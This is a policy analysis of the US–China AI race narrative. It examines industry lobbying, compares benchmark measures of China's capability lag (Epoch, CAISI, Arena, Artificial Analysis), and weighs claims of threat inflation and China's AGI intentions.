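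The industry's side did badly in the November elections and groups that favored safety rules did well, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer. But AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence of what voters thought about China or regulation.

### The 2026 study of the race story

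Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell have made the most direct study of how technology companies spread the story of a race with China in Washington. They traced public statements, testimony and advertisements alongside government contracts, political donations, and the movement of staff between companies, research groups and the White House. One of the four set out much of the study in the Transformer article that recounts Altman's 2017 meeting.

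One account dates the story of an AI race with China to 2017, when China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. His company, now called Meta, later funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race and warned that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. In 2024, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

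Defense contractors also cited the rivalry with China to ask for more government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

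The study found that officials used the same story to justify opposing policies under Presidents Biden and Trump. Under Biden, officials who feared that China might be first to build AGI used the story to justify limits on chip exports. A group of researchers, companies and foundations, including Anthropic, RAND and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, encouraged them. Under Trump, officials and investors close to Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia used it to justify removing regulations and selling more American technology abroad. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, said people in Washington know that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

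The China argument does not always succeed, since Cruz attached it to the moratorium and lost. The study's main limitation is that documents of this kind show who said what and who gained, but not whose mind changed. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026, speakers brought up China in nearly every session of the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and lawmakers. Lawmakers may have learned the argument from the executives, or may have already believed it when the executives made it. Some of the money, such as Scale's 2022 contract, also came before the statements.

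Hashim, who co-wrote the article, edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article discloses this and includes its funder among those who shaped Biden's policy, saying that the foundation funded RAND and helped fund a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also grants that some people who tell the race story sincerely believe it. The study's further claim that the story misdescribes what China is doing needs evidence about China rather than about lobbyists.

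Researchers at Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin and two other universities searched news coverage of large AI events for 27 known ways that companies bend regulation to their own interests, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They found that AI companies frequently claim that red tape harms the national interest, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. This supports the idea that the China argument is part of a wider habit of claiming that regulation harms the national interest, although news coverage misses most private lobbying.

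### What a financial interest proves

A company's claim is poor evidence when the company would profit from it. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that some state law would erase much of America's lead, and then hears OpenAI say that it would. If OpenAI would say this 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the senator's estimate should rise only to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%.

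But the estimate has not fallen, because Huang's wish to sell chips doesn't make China's energy more expensive, and Lehane's interest in free training data doesn't make Chinese developers respect copyright. Showing that a company profits from the China argument gives people a reason to look for other evidence, but critics still have to find that evidence. When someone is offering $5,000 a video, hearing the argument many times is also little better evidence than hearing it once.

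A company with a stake in the outcome can still provide good evidence when it says something that hurts its own case or that outsiders can check. Lehane's admission that R1 was no better than several American models deserves more weight than his warning that the lead was narrowing, because OpenAI gained nothing from the admission. Anthropic's claim about smuggled chips is self-serving, but the company cites a case in which federal prosecutors accused three people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a court can test that accusation.

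Financial interests can also follow from beliefs. Someone who has long thought that AI would decide the balance of power might join an AI company for that reason, and would then both believe the China argument and profit from it. Readers can't tell from a list of donations whether someone believes the argument or makes it only for profit.

Critics of the argument also have interests. In June 2026, the People's Daily article *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* retold Lorenz's findings as an example of how America hypes the "China AI threat". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which would like Americans to worry less about Chinese AI, but that doesn't make Lorenz's report less accurate.

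## How far behind China is, and how that is measured

In 2025, while asking the White House for favors, OpenAI warned that the American lead was narrowing. Testers with less to gain have since compared the two countries' models, and their estimates of China's capability lag in 2026 range from about five weeks to about eight months. Much of that range comes from differences in which tests they used and how they calculated the lag.

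Some testers report China's lag in months. Others report the gap between the two countries' best scores on a given day. The China argument depends on the lag, because a pause uses up time. News reports often quote the gap, which is hard to convert into a lag.

### How Epoch's index works

No single test can rank models over several years. Every strong model now gets nearly full marks on many tests that were hard in 2023, and GPT-4 would fail most of the tasks that separate today's best models. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many standardized tests, called benchmarks, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

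The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, item response theory, which analysts also use to compare students who sit different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Each model has a single capability. The expected score is:

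score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, and a model with a capability of 158 should score about 69%. Only the scores are known at first, so a computer searches for the difficulties, slopes and capabilities that together best reproduce them. This lets Epoch compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, provided other models were run on both. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. Those two values are arbitrary, so only differences between capabilities are meaningful.

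To measure China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score, finds the last day when the leading American model was no better, and counts the time in between. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. American developers built every model that held the record in those years.

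In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. This is a good indirect measure of how far behind China is, because the highest-scoring open-weight models at the time were Chinese. Between January 1 and May 28, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points.

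An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put open-weight models three months and about 7 points behind the frontier. Chinese models averaged seven months behind over nearly the same period. The open-weight gap was smaller because Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024.

### Why 8 points did not mean seven months

Epoch estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, but the measured lag was four months.

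Most of the difference comes from a generous rule about ties. ECI scores have margins of error, so Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the samples, even if it was probably still weaker. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

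The rest probably comes from American progress arriving in jumps. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the next big American advance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 153.5 on November 18. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. The stricter rule counts from Gemini, which puts Kimi five months behind at release. But a straight line between the GPT-5 and Gemini scores would have passed 151.6 in late September, almost seven months before Kimi.

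The number of months that a given point gap represents also changes. According to scaling01, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 160 in June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate of 14 points in five months, an 8-point gap represents only about three months.

Six months is the best of these figures for early 2026 when estimating how much of the US lead a pause would use up, because it is based on a Chinese model actually matching the American score. The four-month figure is closer to a lower limit.

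### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

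Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the questions. CAISI wrote one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78% | 44% |
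| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99% | 96% |

CAISI used a simpler version of Epoch's method to combine these results. It gave each task a difficulty but no slope, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. It weighted all five domains equally. CAISI then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and measured the time between them.

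On CAISI's scale, a model's odds of solving a task rise tenfold with every 400 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from which benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics and science questions, but it was more than 30 percentage points behind on both held-out tests.

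*China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the news site The Decoder, warns that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and points out that the independent tester Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap while CAISI's chart showed a widening one. CAISI does answer to an administration that wants American AI to dominate. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It is also unclear which result the administration would have wanted, since a large lag makes American companies look good but a small one is more useful to anyone making the China argument.

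The weighting is easier to criticize. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst, out of nine, carry half the weight, because the hacking test and the ARC puzzles each make up a whole domain and PortBench makes up half of another. CAISI also had to estimate the hacking score from only some of the tasks. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could use the same results to argue for a much shorter lag. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that it stays out of training data, which means nobody outside CAISI can check it.

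In July, CAISI published a shorter lag for a newer model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, six months earlier. If CAISI wanted to show China falling behind, it would be unlikely to publish this result. However, CAISI had dropped the ARC puzzles and added a second hacking test, so some of the apparent gain may come from the change of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

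### Kimi K3, five weeks or five months behind

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 revived talk that China had caught up. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 pointed out that the list had no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry and no serious mathematics, and that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

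scaling01 then measured K3's lag on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which put it between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, it fell between two OpenAI models from February and March, and the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The two indexes give different results because they weight tasks differently. Artificial Analysis's staff chose their index's weights by hand, and agent work and short coding tasks make up 58% of it. The ECI gives more credit for success on difficult benchmarks. scaling01 therefore treats Artificial Analysis's index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability. That seems fair, although the ECI score was based on only a handful of early results.

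scaling01 also asked how long Chinese developers would need to reach the best American model of the time. The lag looks backward, to when American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking estimate has to guess future progress. Anthropic had given selected users Claude Mythos Preview in April, and scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161. If Chinese progress stayed on trend, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. The forward figure is about twice the backward one because it starts from a much stronger model. On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never cross. On the Artificial Analysis index they cross in late 2027.

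The official test of K3 covered only hacking, so it didn't measure the model's overall lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI. In the first, ExploitBench, they gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the target runs the attacker's own code. The best American models did that on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

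The second experiment was a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got between 28 and 29 steps in. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

These results were preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and a path left open on purpose. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do. An ordinary criminal would face those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

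Other testers have expressed the hacking lag in months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long ones. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. In the autumn, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on a version of Epoch's index made up of hacking tests. Chinese models seem to be weakest at long tasks with many steps, which matter most if AI is to do the work of engineers or soldiers.

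### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best American model scored 1,503 points on the Arena leaderboard and the best Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites that percentage as a sign that American export controls have not created a significant gap.

Arena's scores come from votes. A visitor types in a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A model gains points by winning, and gains more for beating a strong opponent. The method resembles the ratings of chess players, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

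chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

With a 39-point lead, the American model should win about 56% of its comparisons with the Chinese one, excluding ties.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means very little because Arena's scale, like Fahrenheit, has no natural zero. If Arena's operators added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would be 1.6%. If they subtracted 1,000, it would be 8.4%. In both cases the better model would still win 56% of the time.

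The votes also depend on what people ask. If most visitors want a recipe or a polite email, the votes will split almost evenly between two good models, even if one is far better at hacking. Stanford's figures are from March 2026, and a 56 to 44 split means odds of only about 1.3 to 1. A month later, CAISI gave hard tasks to a newer Chinese model and found that the best American model's odds of success were 14 times as high.

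Such percentages have become common. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a figure from Bloomberg's research arm for June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports "around 3 percent" in October and calls it the lowest on record. These two figures and Stanford's probably come from different scales, so they cannot form a trend. Read as one, they would show the gap more than doubling between March and June and then halving by October.

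### The position in December 2026

The newest estimates put the best Chinese model two to three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

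Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Its score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag was 52 days if measured to October 23, when Moonshot opened the model to users, according to The Next Web. By December 3, the 64-day lag had grown to 93 days because no better Chinese open-weight model had come out. A lag measured on a single day depends on how recently each side released a model, so an average over several months is more reliable.

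The gap in scores had widened too. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 368 on the same index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on the ECI. Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an ECI score of 166 in October, already behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). So the American model that Kimi matched was no longer the best one even before Kimi's weights came out.

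| Chinese model | Tester and measure | American model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, nine benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01, ECI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
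| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Raschka, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Fable 5.1 | 2 months |

The table uses different measures for different models, so the rapid narrowing it seems to show may be misleading. Raschka's figures allow a fairer comparison because they all use one index. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. This is good evidence that the lag at release has shrunk on this index. Showing whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is equally close on harder and less familiar work would require a test on private benchmarks.

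Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is missing from the table. Alibaba launched it in mid-November and claimed that it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba did not release the weights, so Raschka's method leaves it out by design. Open-weight models were a good measure of China's progress while nearly all the best Chinese models were open. If more Chinese developers withhold their weights, comparisons between open and closed models will start to understate how close China is.

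### What the scores leave out

Public scores don't cover models that developers haven't released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before any customer did. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest models in July because of legal uncertainty about dangerous abilities, and that longer safety testing adds about another month to the true lag. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they have fewer chips, so they probably have less in reserve.

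A safety law could shrink the measured lag without slowing American research. If a law made American developers test each model for an extra month before release, the lag measured by release dates would shrink by a month, and headlines would report that China was catching up. The developers would lose sales and users would get each model a month later, but neither is a loss of capability.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds open-weight models four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. That difference is in line with CAISI's results for DeepSeek, and Epoch AI accepts that tuning probably makes its own estimate of the lag too short. Old tests can hide differences between models even without tuning, because scores near the top of a scale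 have little room to differ. By the measure in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at the end of 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a scale where 100 is the best result of the period.

These problems help explain why some experts think the lag is longer than the indexes suggest. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open-weight models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

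A score also doesn't show how a developer achieved it. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes a disclosure that DeepSeek's employees wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation and got around OpenAI's restrictions through other companies' routing services. Nobody knows how much this contributed to DeepSeek's results. A developer that gets close by copying might stay two months behind for years without ever being able to lead, and it cannot be distinguished by the lag alone from one that is about to overtake.

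The United States leads China by far more in computing power than in models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that put the American share at about 74%. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, drawing on Stanford's AI Index, says American firms accounted for 96% of capacity at the end of 2025, but that figure counts chips by who designed them (67% Nvidia, 18% Google and 11% Amazon). An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center counts as American, so the 96% measures dependence on American suppliers and greatly overstates how much computing power is in the United States.

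Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. By Feith's account, Huawei's latest chip still trails one Nvidia released in 2022. Feith credits export controls for much of the gap and has reason to stress their success, but CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also describes China's chip shortage as large and growing.

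The gap in spending is similar. Alibaba plans to invest about $18 billion a year, while the four American giants plan to spend an average of over $160 billion each in 2026. Brookings lists limited capital alongside export controls as a reason Chinese developers are short of computing power. The lag is only a few months, which is remarkable given a difference of seven to one in computing power, or nine to one in spending per company. Either computing power matters less than American strategists think, or Chinese developers are making up for the shortage with better engineering and borrowed results.

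The shortage also limits how many copies of a model China can run. Kimi K3 is very large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 finds that it reasons less efficiently than its American rivals, so each answer uses more computing power.

Chinese models often do better on price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its correct answers cost between 53% less and 41% more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index in September, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the prices are public. For many businesses, a much cheaper model that is four months behind is the better buy. Mozilla estimates that in about four months, closed models become able to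 handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That could matter a great deal to someone who wants a day's programming done without supervision, but it hardly matters for summarizing a document in a minute.

Adoption is a separate measure, and it doesn't always follow capability. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy built on open models and rapid use of AI across the economy, while American developers concentrate on the frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet when CAISI (2025) tested it, but in its first month it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1, and less than a twentieth as many as an open-weight model from OpenAI, over the equivalent period. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, or never use it at all.

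### Which figure fits which argument

If winning means having the better models, the right measure is how far China lags on tests that developers could not prepare for. In 2026 that lag was probably six to eight months, with a low estimate of two to three months for the newest Chinese model. China is therefore close behind, as the argument's first premise requires. If China's progress did not depend on America's at all, a unilateral pause that delayed American developers by six months would cut an eight-month American lead to two months, and turn a three-month American lead into a three-month Chinese one. The argument against a long unilateral pause is stronger than it was in May 2024, when the American lead was 14 months, the largest that Epoch measured, and the same pause would have left the United States eight months ahead.

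If winning means wider use, prices, customers and downloads matter much more than the lag or the gap. The most relevant ranking may be the one for open-weight models, where China leads. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model as of December 3, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A pause on frontier training would not change that ranking much, but a rule that discouraged American companies from publishing their weights might.

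The hacking tests come closest to measuring the abilities that matter for military strength. The best Chinese models are four to seven months behind on these tests, but hacking is only one part of warfare, and the number of copies of a model that a country can run may matter more than a few months' lead in quality. Public leaderboards are the least relevant measure for people who fear that China will reach superhuman AI first. What developers have not released and how much computing power each side can devote to research are more relevant to that fear. The United States is far ahead in computing power, but there is no public measure of unreleased models.

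## The charge that the Chinese threat is inflated

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, so critics who call the Chinese threat exaggerated should specify which part they mean. They could mean that Chinese AI is weaker than American politicians and companies claim, that China is not trying to reach superhuman AI first, or that a Chinese lead would do less harm than Americans fear. People often make all three claims at once, but someone could be right about China's intentions and wrong about its models.

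### A definition and a test

Foreign policy scholars call the exaggeration of danger "threat inflation". The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall's definition of it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The introduction to *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on the subject, concedes that many scholars find this definition imperfect. Disinterested analysts are hard to find, and the word "attempt" suggests that the exaggeration is deliberate, when people can also exaggerate a danger they sincerely fear.

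Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* defines threat inflation more broadly, as any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, whether or not the speaker is lying. Politicians often do this by describing a worst case without saying how likely it is. For example, Vice President Vance warned, without giving odds, that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

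The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes deliberate exaggeration from honest misjudgment and from fear that spreads without leaders encouraging it. People in a strong country may be prone to misjudgment. *The Damocles Delusion* reports survey experiments in which a sense of power made Americans rely more on intuition, which led them to see greater threats. Americans could therefore overestimate the threat from China even if they had no financial motive to do so.

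A claim about the Chinese threat was inflated if it went beyond the evidence available at the time, whatever the speaker's motive. If the claim changed when the speaker's interests changed, rather than when the evidence did, honest error is a less likely explanation.

It is not always clear whether a warning about China reflects the speaker's interest or the evidence. In 2016, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Two years later, facing possible regulation, he told senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". His claim seems to have followed his interest, but China had published its plan to lead the world in AI in the meantime, so the evidence had changed as well.

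Interests can also lead people to play down a threat. According to the Cato Institute chapter, exporters can be expected to do this when the response to the threat would lose them a market, which fits Nvidia's opposition to chip controls. The chapter also says that learning about foreign threats takes substantial resources, so most of what the public hears comes from governments and people connected to them. Chinese AI is a partial exception, because anyone can download and test the open-weight models. This makes exaggerated claims about China's capability easier to catch than those about its intent.

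### Is China's capability exaggerated?

Public figures have made many claims about China's position since 2023, and later measurements allow a rough check on them. The most recent claim below is from Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
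| April 2023 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | A six-month pause "will simply benefit China" | A Chinese model took 14 months to beat GPT-4 | China would have gained, but not the lead |
| 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding, citing Chinese researchers | Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind | The same 14 months | Overstated the lag |
| August 2024 | Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz | Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" | 14 months behind in May 2024, about four in January 2025 | Right |
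| January 2025 | David Sacks, White House | DeepSeek's R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" | R1 was 130 days behind | Fair |
| March 2025 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI | The American lead "is not wide and is narrowing" | The same 130 days | Fair |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China was "going to win", then "nanoseconds behind" | Average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025 | Overstated China's position, then partly corrected it |
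| July 2026 | Alvin Graylin | Chinese models were comparable, at a tenth of the price | Kimi K3 was three to five months behind; in September the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the best closed one | Close on capability, probably overstated on price |

The 14-month and 130-day figures come from different indexes, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Most of the speakers gave no figure, which makes their claims hard to disprove.

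The skeptics Toner, Xiao and Ding made the largest numerical error. Huang overstated China's position, since neither Epoch nor CAISI had put China ahead. He softened his claim soon afterward, though nothing about Chinese AI had changed, so the first version was probably not a careful estimate. Ramaswamy, Sacks and Lehane all wanted fewer rules for American companies, which gave them an interest in what they said about China's lag, but all three described it accurately.

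DW wrote that China had gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". But after 2023, the lag never exceeded 14 months by Epoch's measure, so some of the apparent leap came from people correcting an old underestimate of China.

Academic critics of the race story have a similar problem. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications from 2024 or earlier that discuss an "AI cold war", along with documents from government bodies and think tanks. The publications that accuse others of exaggerating China's capability rely on counts of notable models (61 American, 15 Chinese), on patents, and on the market value of technology companies, where America led by more than six to one in 2020. These figures show that the American industry was much bigger, but they are weak evidence of how soon the best Chinese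 model would match the best American one, and all the publications appeared before R1. Critics also cite the "missile gap" of the 1950s, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) counts among mistaken races, but that mistake is not evidence that the Chinese threat in AI is inflated.

The charge that China's AI capability was exaggerated was reasonable in 2023, when some opponents of a pause talked as if a six-month pause could give China the lead. By 2025, it no longer worked as a general reply to the China argument.

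### What R1 and Kimi K3 did to the debate

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson think rivals could tell from o1's success alone that the approach was worth pursuing. R1 shocked people who had assumed that export controls were keeping China well behind. Most of R1's developers had also studied at Chinese universities, so China did not seem to depend on Western education either.

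According to He and Heeks, Beijing praised DeepSeek as an example of China's open approach to innovation, officials in Washington called it a wake-up call, and American chief executives told Congress that the United States had to win. Politicians from both parties also spoke of winning. Abiri quotes Senator Cantwell, a Democrat, who said at a hearing that May, "we want to win against China".

People used R1 to support opposite policies. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. But the order mainly imposed basic reporting duties, and OpenAI had developed and released o1 while it was in force. Sacks had good evidence that China was close, but no evidence that the order had helped it catch up. Supporters of export controls wanted the controls tightened because they believed that DeepSeek had relied on American chips that it bought before the controls, obtained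 through shell companies or used remotely in other countries.

R1 strengthened a campaign that was already under way. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Wang had been making the same case for years.

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, DW reported that Trump had threatened to block American access to Chinese models and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over stolen intellectual property. China's government called this "technological bullying". Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributed K3 mostly to talent, infrastructure and money rather than distillation. She also suggested that some Chinese models resemble students who have learned to pass a test without fully understanding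 the subject.

R1 and K3 are good evidence against the assumption that warnings about China must be hype. Twice in 18 months, a Chinese developer came much closer to the American frontier than many people had expected. An American policy that is safe only if China stays years behind would have failed both times.

### Does China want to win the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, one of the researchers behind the 2026 study of lobbying, accuses Americans of exaggerating China's intent. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned that talk of a race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. A race needs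 at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he argues that the idea of a contest for lasting global dominance is almost entirely American. The real race to AGI, he argues, is between companies based mostly in the United States.

The evidence comes mainly from Chinese policy. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it.

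Washington has been more explicit. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Sam Altman went far beyond the evidence when he told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started such a program, and he was asking for billions of dollars at the time. Of companies' claims about China, his most clearly looks like threat inflation.

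A serious state effort to build AGI, even a secret one left out of public plans, would have to bring together a large share of China's computing power. Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do this.

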